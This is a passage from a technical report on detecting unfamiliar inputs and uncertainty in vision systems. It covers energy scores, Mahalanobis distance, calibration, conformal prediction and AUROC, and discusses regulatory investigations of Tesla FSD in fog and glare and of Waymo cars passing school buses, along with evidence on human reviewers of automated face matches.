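### Softmax shares and energy

The simplest monitor raises an alarm if the highest softmax share falls below a threshold. It can't distinguish between the car and the sofa in the first section, because their raw scores (4, 2 and 1 for the car, and 1, −1 and −2 for the sofa) give the same shares.

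The *energy score* keeps the information that softmax throws away:

energy = −log(*e*^*z*₁ + *e*^*z*₂ + … + *e*^*z*ₖ)

Here *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the raw scores and the logarithm is natural. The exponentials of the scores add up to 64.7 for the car and 3.22 for the sofa, and the logs of these sums are 4.17 and 1.17. The energies are therefore −4.17 and −1.17, so a monitor that rejects any input with an energy above −3 accepts the car and rejects the sofa.

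The sofa's scores were invented to make this work, and a real sofa's might not be so low. Ordinary training depends only on the shares, so adding 3 to every raw score for a picture leaves the training error unchanged. Networks often give familiar pictures larger totals, but only as a by-product. If the sofa's castors and high back activated the features for wheels and a windscreen, it might score 5, 3 and 2. The log would then be 5.17, and the sofa would look more familiar than the car.

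### Distance in feature space

Another kind of monitor ignores the answer and measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures. The *Mahalanobis distance* does this by counting a difference as large only if the feature normally varies little. For one category,

squared distance = (*x* − *μ*) Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ

where *x* is the picture's list of features, *μ* is the average list for the category, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. The monitor calculates this for every category and keeps the smallest result.

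When the features vary independently, the formula divides each feature's difference from the average by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. Suppose cars average 10 on one feature and 5 on another, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. A picture with features 13 and 5 differs from the average by 3 on the first feature, so its squared distance is (3 ÷ 1)² = 9. A picture with features 10 and 9 differs by 4 on the second feature, but its squared distance is (4 ÷ 4)² = 1.

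A simpler version measures how far an image is from the nearest training pictures. Schmidt and colleagues propose it for changes that affect the whole image, such as fog, because it doesn't require a classifier. They use a separate method that scores each pixel to detect unknown objects, since a small box on the road barely changes the features of the whole image.

Distance-based detection fails when the network never learned the features that distinguish the new object from familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart with about 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because a network can separate cats from trucks without learning what separates cats from dogs. The Mahalanobis distance was barely better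 than chance at telling the dogs from the familiar pictures.

Larger networks learn more features, but most of them are irrelevant to any particular unfamiliar thing and add noise to the distance. When Li and colleagues kept only the most useful directions in feature space, detection scores rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, they needed the unfamiliar pictures to find those directions. The directions that helped with one collection of pictures also made detection worse on others, so a developer who tunes a monitor on lost cargo may make it worse at detecting animals.

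### Disagreement among several models

A developer can also train several networks on the same task, starting each from different random numbers, and treat disagreement as a warning. The usual measure uses *entropy*, which is 0 when an answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more options:

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …)

disagreement = entropy of the average answer − average entropy of the separate answers

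If two networks each give "car" and "bicycle" 50%, their average answer has an entropy of 1, using logarithms to base 2, and so does each separate answer. The disagreement is the entropy of the average answer minus the average of the separate entropies, so here it is 0: the picture is ambiguous to both networks. If one network gives "car" 100% and the other gives "bicycle" 100%, the average answer is still 50–50, but each separate entropy is 0, so the disagreement is 1. High disagreement picks out cases where the networks learned different rules, which is more likely on pictures unlike their training data.

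Li and colleagues object that more training data makes the networks agree. They argue that with unlimited familiar pictures the disagreement would vanish, even though unfamiliar pictures would still exist. They demonstrated this on the last layer of a network that sorted aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, where detection got worse as the training set grew.

That argument is strongest for a small layer whose parameters the data can fully determine. A large network has many settings that agree on every familiar picture but differ on others, so separately trained networks may still disagree on unfamiliar ones. Shared pretrained features are a more practical concern, as with the depth estimators in the first section. Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing as running one.

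### Calibration

Calibration concerns the third question, whether an answer is likely to be wrong. To test it, developers group a system's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If 600 answers average 95% confidence and 90% of them are right, while another 400 average 70% confidence and 60% are right, the error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10, or 7 percentage points.

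A common fix, *temperature scaling*, divides all the raw scores by one number, which developers choose so that the confidences fit a set of held-out pictures. Dividing the car's scores by 2 gives 2, 1 and 0.5, and its top share drops from 0.84 to 0.63. The sofa's top share also drops to 0.63, so temperature scaling lowers both confidences without distinguishing the sofa from the car.

Calibration also depends on the objects in front of the system. Suppose that, on familiar objects, answers with a confidence of 84% are right 84% of the time. If one in ten of these answers now concerns an object that isn't on the system's list, only about 76% will be right, but the stated confidence will still be 84%. A buyer should therefore ask for calibration results from the place where the system will be used, split by conditions such as night and rain.

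### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single answer with a list of possible answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one. A developer takes *n* pictures that the network didn't train on and scores each as 1 minus the share that the network gave to the correct label. To allow an error rate of *α*, the developer sorts these scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position

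*k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

as the cut-off. With 999 pictures and an error rate of 5%, *k* is 950. If the 950th score is 0.90, the system returns every label with a share of at least 0.10. For the car, with shares of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, that means "car or bicycle".

The list will contain the right label at least 95% of the time on average, however poor the network is, because a poor network produces longer lists. The proof assumes that new pictures come from the same distribution as the 999, so the guarantee does not cover the sofa, which also gets "car or bicycle". Even on familiar scenes, the guarantee holds only on average. If nine in ten pictures are taken during the day, a system that is right 98% of the time by day and 68% at night still reaches 95%.

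The method can also set a monitor's threshold. If the monitor flags only pictures that look stranger than about 95% of the 999, it will flag at most about 5% of familiar pictures. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee how many unfamiliar pictures the monitor will catch.

### Measuring a monitor

Researchers usually report *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture is rated as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1.

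AUROC covers every threshold, but a product uses only one. A second measure, often written FPR@95, therefore fixes the threshold so that the monitor accepts 95% of familiar pictures, and reports how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. The two can give very different impressions. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, they correspond like this:

| AUROC | Unfamiliar pictures accepted when 95% of familiar ones are |
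|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

FPR@95 can also mean the opposite. In the road tests described earlier, the threshold is set to catch 95% of the *unknown* pixels, and FPR@95 is the percentage of ordinary pixels that the network wrongly flags. Readers have to check which convention each paper uses before comparing figures.

If a detector accepts 95% of familiar pictures and its camera supplies ten frames a second, it will wrongly reject 5% of 36,000 frames an hour, which gives 1,800 false alarms. Many of these would come in clusters, since neighbouring frames look alike. Together they make up three minutes of driving, which is still far too much for a system that brakes or calls for help each time.

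Waiting for three flagged frames in a row would cut the false alarms to between four and five an hour if the frames were independent. They aren't, so the real number would be higher, and the wait would delay each alarm by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 45 mph travels 4 m. The developer can instead make the threshold stricter. Allowing only one false alarm an hour means flagging only one familiar frame in 36,000. On the bell curves above, a monitor with an excellent benchmark score, an AUROC of 0.99, would then miss about 77% of unfamiliar frames, making it nearly useless in a car.

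### What benchmarks show

Li and colleagues tested four monitors on 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, including large modern designs. Each monitor used one measure based on the classifier's raw scores: highest softmax probability, highest raw score, energy or entropy. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar pictures, the monitors also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

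One cause was that a network can be uncertain about a familiar picture. Many ImageNet photographs show several things, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug, so it is reasonable for a network to divide its confidence among several labels. When the researchers compared familiar pictures of this kind with unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. The networks also made the opposite error, labelling photographs of striped surfaces as confidently as familiar objects.

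Combining distance with confidence helped some networks on pictures of textures, but gave no clear advantage on two other collections. Bigger networks did better. Li and colleagues tested the largest, a DINO network trained on internet-scale data, by training a simple classifier on its features for both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. No real monitor would have that help, yet on the hardest comparison the classifier's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

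They call that gap irreducible, which is a little too strong. Their classifier could draw only a straight boundary between the two groups, and a curved one might do better. The results also come from whole photographs sorted into ImageNet's categories, so the 60% is not an estimate for a car or a phone app.

Monitors based on vision-language models can use words as well as pictures. One design compares the picture with the names of known categories and with a long list of other names, and flags it if the other names fit better. A driving monitor can therefore include "sofa" on its list without having been trained on pictures of sofas on roads. In the road tests described earlier, recent methods of this general type did well when scored on single pixels but were much weaker at finding whole objects.

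The list is still finite, and lengthening it made ordinary recognition worse in the experiment by Miller and colleagues. A developer could instead ask a model in plain words whether anything in the picture is unusual or unreadable. But the open models that Karamolegkou and colleagues tested rarely noticed when the thing asked about was absent, so a monitor that works this way would need to be tested separately on that kind of question.

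### Can any method detect everything unfamiliar?

Some of the difficulty is mathematical. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends results published with colleagues in 2022, Fang (2024) studies whether a method with enough training examples can, with high probability, get as close as desired to the best possible detector. Fang found a condition that must hold for this to be possible and proved that it fails in several scenarios.

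The simplest case is overlap, where an unfamiliar scene produces the same image as a familiar one. For example, if a lorry has a life-size photograph of an open road printed on its back, the camera image at the right distance could be the same as one of a real open road. A detector that accepts the real road must then accept the lorry too, whatever the detector's design and however many pictures it was trained on.

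*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that detection can be impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. Roughly, this is because the training pictures are only samples. The method has to estimate where the familiar region ends, and unfamiliar inputs may lie where that estimate is wrong.

Both papers still find cases where detection can be learned. Fang notes that some of the conditions behind the impossibility results may not hold in practice, and works out when detection is learnable in some practical scenarios. The 2025 paper relaxes the standard by letting the amount of training data needed vary from case to case, and several negative results then become positive. The theorems do rule out a detector that works for anything at all, so a maker who claims that its monitor recognises "any unknown situation" is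 promising too much. A narrower claim, such as recognising "solid objects over 20 cm high on a dry motorway", can be tested.

Li and colleagues make a broader criticism. The usual monitors measure whether features are unusual or an answer is uncertain, they argue, and neither is the same as whether the picture comes from a different distribution. Bayes' rule gives the quantity they would prefer:

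odds that a picture is unfamiliar = odds beforehand × (chance of the picture if unfamiliar ÷ chance of the picture if familiar)

Even a perfect model of familiar pictures gives only how likely an input is among familiar pictures, not how likely it is among unfamiliar ones. One paper illustrates this with a single measurement that averages 0 for familiar inputs and 2 for unfamiliar ones, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. Readings of 3 and −3 are equally rare among familiar inputs, so a monitor that flags rare readings treats them alike. But a reading of 3 is about 55 times as common among unfamiliar inputs as among familiar ones, while a reading of −3 is about 3,000 times as common among familiar inputs as among unfamiliar ones.

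Training a network on examples of unfamiliar things helps it detect others, but only those similar to the examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". It classified bottles and cans as something else, but not hamsters or mice, which resemble porcupines more than cups. In another experiment, they trained a network to make low-confidence predictions on a large set of outside pictures. This improved detection on most tests of new categories, but accuracy fell by over 10% on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. A car trained this way might detect more debris but recognise fewer pedestrians in unusual light.

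Their criticism is convincing against anyone who sells these scores as a general test of unfamiliarity, but weaker against using them as an easily computed, partial alarm. They count it as an error when a monitor flags a cluttered but familiar photograph, yet a blind user may well want a warning there, because the answer is more likely to be wrong. A monitor that doesn't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs can still be useful for predicting wrong answers, provided its maker measures how well it predicts them.

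### Glare, fog and dust

Developers train recognition networks to give the same answer in fog as in clear air. Li and colleagues point out that this conflicts with using the same network's output to detect that conditions have changed. The better the training works, the less the fog affects that output. This is a good reason to design a sensor monitor to work from the raw image, where it can check for lost contrast, overexposed areas, blur or pixels that never change.

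Fog shows how specific such a check has to be. In even fog, contrast falls with distance:

contrast at distance *d* = original contrast × *e*^(−3*d* ÷ *V*)

Here *V* is the visibility, the distance at which about 5% of the contrast is left. With a visibility of 100 m, a car 20 m away keeps 55% of its contrast and one 80 m away keeps 9%. The road just ahead can look sharp while a stopped lorry further on has vanished, so an average over the whole image may hide the problem. Safety depends on whether the car can stop within the distance at which its cameras still detect things. A camera also can't directly detect that something is missing, because a road with a vehicle hidden by fog looks like an empty road.

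### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It added a *degradation detection system*, which is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened investigation PE24031 into that system on 17 October 2024. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the investigation began with four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. NHTSA had counted nine crashes by the time it closed the first stage on 18 March 2026. Its closing summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), finds that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately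 before the crash. Tesla's responses had revealed more crashes of this type, and in each one FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The sensor was impaired and the answer was wrong, and the monitor either missed the impairment or reported it too late. Low sun and fog are common, and a large fleet has presumably recorded a lot of both, so a test for unfamiliar pictures might not have flagged them either.

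The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had already had it. The analysis implies that the other six would probably have happened anyway.

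Tesla also described a more fundamental fix on an earnings call in April 2025, saying that a breakthrough in "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The phrase suggests that the network receives less processed sensor data than a finished picture, which could preserve detail in bright areas. It would not help where fog or dust stops light from reaching the camera. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed its update or which cars had it.

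Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that Elon Musk's explanation for removing radar at the time was that the cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier. Jalopnik objects that radar works well in the very conditions in which cameras fail. The nine crashes lend some support to that objection, but NHTSA has not found that radar would have prevented them.

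Tesla's wider defence is its crash rate. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives Tesla's figures as one major collision per 5.1 to 5.7 million miles with FSD on, compared with one per 2.1 million miles when people drive Teslas with active safety features. Even if the comparison is fair, these figures are averages over all conditions, so a system could easily be safer overall but more dangerous in low sun.

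NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. On 2 July 2026 it sent Tesla a long list of questions, with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is worth reading for anyone who has to question a supplier, because it asks for the figures that reveal whether a monitor works:

- how long the system takes to recognise fog or glare after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver
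- the threshold for an alert, with counts of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct silences
- how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust the training and test sets contain
- which conditions the system cannot recognise at all
- whether changes that reduced false braking also caused more missed detections

The letter also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It asks Tesla whether public claims are accurate, including Musk's statement that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions".

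Even full answers to NHTSA's request won't give a crash rate for poor visibility, because the agency asked for mileage by month, driving mode and model, but not by weather. NHTSA also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so the count of nine is best treated as a minimum.

The investigation still seems to be open. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a Tesla hit a parked patrol car in California on 13 October, describes it as continuing, and no resulting recall or answers from Tesla appear to be public. The driver in the October crash reportedly said he was asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active or that poor visibility played any part, so the crash shouldn't be added to the nine yet.

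In the July letter, NHTSA asks Tesla why it changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks whether Tesla tested how these changes affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and take over.

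## Stopping, declining to answer or asking a person

A warning about fog is useful only if somebody or something acts on it in time. When a system has low confidence in its answer, it can look again, stop or decline to answer, avoid situations it handles badly, or ask a person. Each option has drawbacks, which depend on the job.

| Response | Car | Police face search | App for a blind user |
|---|---|---|---|
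| Slow down or look again | A longer journey, and impatient traffic behind | Days spent finding a better picture | Another photograph, which is hard to aim |
| Stop or decline to answer | A blocked lane, or a crash from behind | A lost lead, if the suspect was in the gallery | No dose, menu or bus number |
| Restrict where or when it operates | No service on some roads or at some hours | No searches with poor CCTV images, which police often have | No answers about doses, even when the label is legible |
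| Ask a person | A wait for a reply that may be wrong | A reviewer's time, and the risk that the reviewer picks a lookalike | Money, delay or lost privacy |

Declining to answer does the least harm in a police search, because no moving vehicle or walking user depends on the answer while officers look for other evidence. With the older British software, a slightly stricter threshold removed most of the false candidates and few of the correct ones.

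### Why stopping is not always safe

For a car, slowing down is usually the best first response, since it shortens the stopping distance while the cameras gather more images. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, gives Waymo's account that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it touched her. Under steady braking,

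speed at impact² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

Braking from 17 mph to 6 mph or less reduced the square of the car's speed by at least 17² − 6², or 253. The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car going 15 mph before it reached the child, because 15² is only 225. The 17 and 6 mph figures are Waymo's, and two federal agencies opened investigations. No monitor could have flagged a child the cameras couldn't see, but a car doesn't need to see a child to drive slowly past a school at the start of the day.

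Stopping can be dangerous. A car that stops on a freeway may be hit from behind, and one that stops on a flooding road may be swept away. Cars with the same software can also all meet the same difficulty at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo's cars stopped and caused gridlock, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications* (2026). HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises*, which summarizes other outlets' reporting, adds that one emergency vehicle was stuck for 40 minutes and that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand.

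A car must interpret the scene correctly even to pull over safely. In October 2023, a car driven by a person knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise then recalled its fleet to change how the cars respond after a crash.

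### Answering more often or being right more often

An app that can decline a question has to trade the share of questions it answers against the share of its answers that are wrong. In the diary study of GPT-4o, 22.2% of answerable questions got a false answer and the app declined another 10.8%. Dividing 22.2 by the 89.2% that it did not decline gives 25%, so about a quarter of the answers people heard contained something false. (The figure is 26% without the few questions that the app ignored or failed to process.)

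Refusals reduce that share only if they fall on the right questions. Suppose an app would get 250 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all:

| Refusals | Right answers given | Wrong answers given | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 750 | 250 | 25% |
| 108, chosen at random | 669 | 223 | 25% |
| 108, half of which would have been wrong | 696 | 196 | 22% |
| 108, all of which would have been wrong | 750 | 142 | 16% |
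| 300, two thirds of which would have been wrong | 650 | 50 | 7% |

Random refusals give results close to the study's figures, sparing the user 27 wrong answers but withholding 81 right ones. It is plausible that the real app did little better, because most of its refusals to read text were about sensitive content, not legibility. The last row shows what a decent monitor could achieve, though it would also withhold 100 right answers.

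Whether that price is worth paying depends on the question. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is right, *w* the harm of a wrong answer and *r* the harm of a refusal. Answering does less harm on average if (1 − *p*) × *w* is less than *r*, which means

*p* > 1 − *r* ÷ *w*

If hearing the wrong dish on a menu is twice as bad as hearing nothing, the app should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. If hearing the wrong dose of a medicine is 100 times as bad as hearing nothing, it should answer only above 99%. A single threshold for a whole app is therefore a poor idea. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule for setting such thresholds in the 1950s, for machines that read printed characters. The rule works only if the app's estimate of its chance of being right is calibrated on pictures like the user's own.

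A refusal also does less harm if it includes what the user can do next. A user who hears "The dose isn't on this side of the box" loses a few seconds turning the box, but one who hears "I can't help with that" may give up.

### The bus on East Oltorf Street

A driverless car can request help from a person through *remote assistance*, in which a worker elsewhere gives the car information or advice while the software keeps driving. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, that shows how this can make a cautious car less safe.

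At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus was stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and dry.

An empty Waymo car, coming the other way in the left eastbound lane, was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then drove past the bus in the other westbound lane. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time in the right eastbound lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The vehicle behind the Waymo followed, becoming the sixth to pass the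 bus, and nobody crashed.

The car had acted safely before it asked the question. Shepardson writes that the passing traffic prompted the question, but the NTSB gives only the order of events and hasn't yet explained the agent's answer. The agent may have had a poor view, too little time or a badly timed image. The question's wording may also have contributed, because "no" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two separate questions would have removed that ambiguity.

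Whatever the reason, a single "no" was apparently enough to release the car. Suppose its own images had put the chance of active signals at 90%, and agents answer 98% of such questions correctly. The odds after a "no" are

9 × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) = 0.18 to 1

so there would still be about a 16% chance that children were boarding. Waymo has not published the real figures, and the agent's errors may not be independent of the car's if both depend on the same cameras. But a wrong "yes" costs a minute's wait and a wrong "no" could kill a child, so the two answers shouldn't need the same amount of evidence. A safer rule would require a second agent to confirm a "no", or keep the car still for as long as its own software detects a stop arm.

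Remote assistance also has to cope with sudden surges in demand. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, about eight agents are busy on average. If a power cut makes every car send a request every two minutes, that rises to 250. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo said that a spike in requests for confirmation had caused a backlog, and that the delays added to the congestion.

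### A recall that may not have worked

Waymo had supposedly fixed its cars' behaviour around school buses two months earlier. In September 2025, one of its cars in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus, then driven round the front of it, close to pupils getting off. NHTSA opened the first federal inquiry that October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on a single media report, and judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

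In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars were designed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road. The car had identified the bus correctly, so a better camera or a monitor for unfamiliar objects would not have helped. Waymo knew of 12 related citations. It installed new software on the affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December.

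The incidents continued. The city's school district counted 19 illegal passes by 20 November, an average of 1.5 a week, in a letter to Waymo (Austin ISD, 2025). Five came after Waymo had written on 5 November that the updates were in place, although some of those cars may not yet have received them. In one of the five, a pupil who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Two or three more violations followed, and the total had reached 24 by mid-January.

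In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the total is not public and that a query is not a finding.

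"Most" is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the period after the fix is much longer than the one before it. In Austin, the rate seems to have fallen to about 0.6 violations a week, based on five in the eight weeks to mid-January, though that period includes the winter holiday. The fix may even have corrected the defect Waymo described, since the car on East Oltorf Street waited properly until a person gave it the wrong answer. But the district's transport director said some cars had not stopped at all, which Waymo's account doesn't explain well. Even if the fix worked for that defect, children may still be at risk from other causes.

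Waymo replied that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a record of the offence. Austin's buses have cameras for this. In Atlanta, reports depend on people who happen to be watching, according to Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*.

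### Whether to keep driving

The school district asked Waymo to take its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the problem was solved, and Waymo refused. Five months later, Waymo restricted driving near flood-prone fast roads on the same day that one empty car drove into floodwater. Cost probably explains the difference, since floods close a few roads on a few days, while the district's hours covered both rush hours on every school day.

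Waymo's best argument for continuing to operate is that its passengers would otherwise travel in cars driven by people. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports a Waymo spokesperson's claim that its vehicles have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human benchmarks. If so, parking the fleet for eight hours a day could increase injuries overall. Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January were ordinary traffic, and cameras on Austin's buses record just over 7,000 illegal passes a year.

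That injury figure covers all driving, however. Koopman estimates that around school buses, Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than human drivers'. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it depends on Waymo's share of Austin's traffic. He also notes that only about 2% of human offenders in Austin get caught again, while Waymo's fleet, which he treats as one driver, offended dozens of times.

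Waymo had options between full service and none. Koopman suggests putting safety drivers in the cars during bus hours, or using bus-tracking apps to route the cars around the stops. Either would have kept most of the benefit that Waymo claims. He also asks what criteria a company should use to decide whether to suspend service when its software is known to break a traffic law, and whether outsiders should have a say. A buyer can ask for those criteria in writing before the first incident, when nobody yet knows what the company will have to give up to meet them.

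### Drivers who supervise automation

In many cars, the person asked for help is in the driving seat. Teslas rely on this even when their warnings come late, and Uber relied on it in Tempe. The operator's phone may not have been the whole problem there, and even a driver who is watching the road may not step in.

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment with 106 drivers. Each drove for about 30 minutes with automation that worked almost perfectly. Then the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the automation did not avoid. Among 76 of the drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it. Reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent the crashes. The drivers had apparently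 expected the car to avoid the object.

People may feel safer on a test track than on a road, so 28% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. The experiment is still a problem for any carmaker whose safety argument depends on a camera that checks where the driver is looking, because the camera can't detect what the driver expects the car to do.

More warning helps drivers take over from the car. In a simulator experiment, *Take Over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' notice before they had to deal with an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally worse. A car at 45 mph covers about 140 m in seven seconds. If fog has cut visibility to 100 m, its cameras can't give seven seconds' notice of a stopped lorry, so the car has to slow down before it can detect whether anything is there.

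### Reviewers who choose from candidates

Police usually answer doubts about face searches by saying that a person checks the result. The best-known test of such checks is *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* by White, Dunn and colleagues (2015). They took candidate lists from a system that screened Australian passport applications for fraud, and asked people to decide whether each list included the person in a new photograph. Students made errors on more than half the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners were more accurate than both groups by 20 percentage points.

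People find these lists hard to judge because the software has already removed everyone who is easy to rule out, and better software leaves even closer lookalikes.

Experience with the software did not help the passport officers, and short courses don't seem to help much either. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do Professional Facial Image Comparison Training Courses Work?*, measured accuracy before and after real courses for police and government staff. Courses of an hour or half a day produced no improvement, although 93% of the trainees believed they had got better. A three-day course produced small gains on some tests but not others. If a police force responds to criticism by giving its reviewers an afternoon of training, it will therefore probably raise their confidence more than their accuracy.

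Longer professional training looks more promising. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, tested people on 20 difficult pairs of faces. The median AUROC was 0.93 for forensic examiners and 0.68 for students. Training alone may not explain this gap, because the examiners may also have had more talent, and they had up to three months and could use their own tools. Still, the result suggests that we should not expect a detective who glances at a phone for a few seconds to perform like an examiner.

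### Keeping the second opinion independent

Phillips and colleagues also found that combining one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's score gave better results than combining two examiners' ratings. The examiners gave their ratings without seeing the algorithm's score, whereas a reviewer in police work usually sees the algorithm's result first.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured the effect of that order in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*. More than 300 volunteers rated how similar two faces were, some after seeing a label that gave an earlier decision, "same" or "different". The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whether the volunteers were told that a computer or a person had made the decision. The labels changed how readily volunteers called a pair a match, but not how well they told matching pairs from non-matching ones. When software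 returns a lookalike, its "same" label can therefore make a reviewer more likely to accept the wrong person.

Professionals can be influenced in a similar way. In *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (2012), Dror, Wertheim and colleagues slipped 3,680 computer-generated candidate lists into the normal casework of 23 fingerprint examiners and varied where the true match appeared. The examiners were more likely to make false identifications near the top of the list, even when the correct print was further down.

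The obvious remedy is to hide the scores, shuffle the candidates and have the reviewer write down a judgement before seeing the machine's. There is fairly strong evidence that scores and rankings sway people, but only indirect evidence that hiding them prevents wrongful arrests, because none of these experiments followed a case to its end. Shuffling may also make reviewers slower and cause them to miss more true matches, because the top candidate is more likely than the others to be right.

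Checking for other kinds of evidence, such as proof that the candidate was elsewhere, would probably help more than any change to the list, as the arrests in Florida and North Dakota suggest. No trial seems to have measured how many false matches such checks catch.

An operator can measure how often its human checkers make mistakes by mixing cases with known answers into their normal work. Waymo could send its agents recorded scenes of school buses, and a police force could give its reviewers lists of possible matches that don't include the right person. By the rule of three, 300 such cases with no mistakes would suggest an error rate below about 1%, which is still high for a fleet that meets school buses every morning.

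## Testing for situations nobody has listed

Planted cases reveal only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and tests of a whole system have the same limit. A good test programme therefore has five stages: listed hazards; systematic changes of light, weather and viewpoint; simulation; supervised trials; and monitoring in use. The later stages depend less on what testers can imagine, but their results take longer to collect and are harder to interpret.

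### Listed hazards

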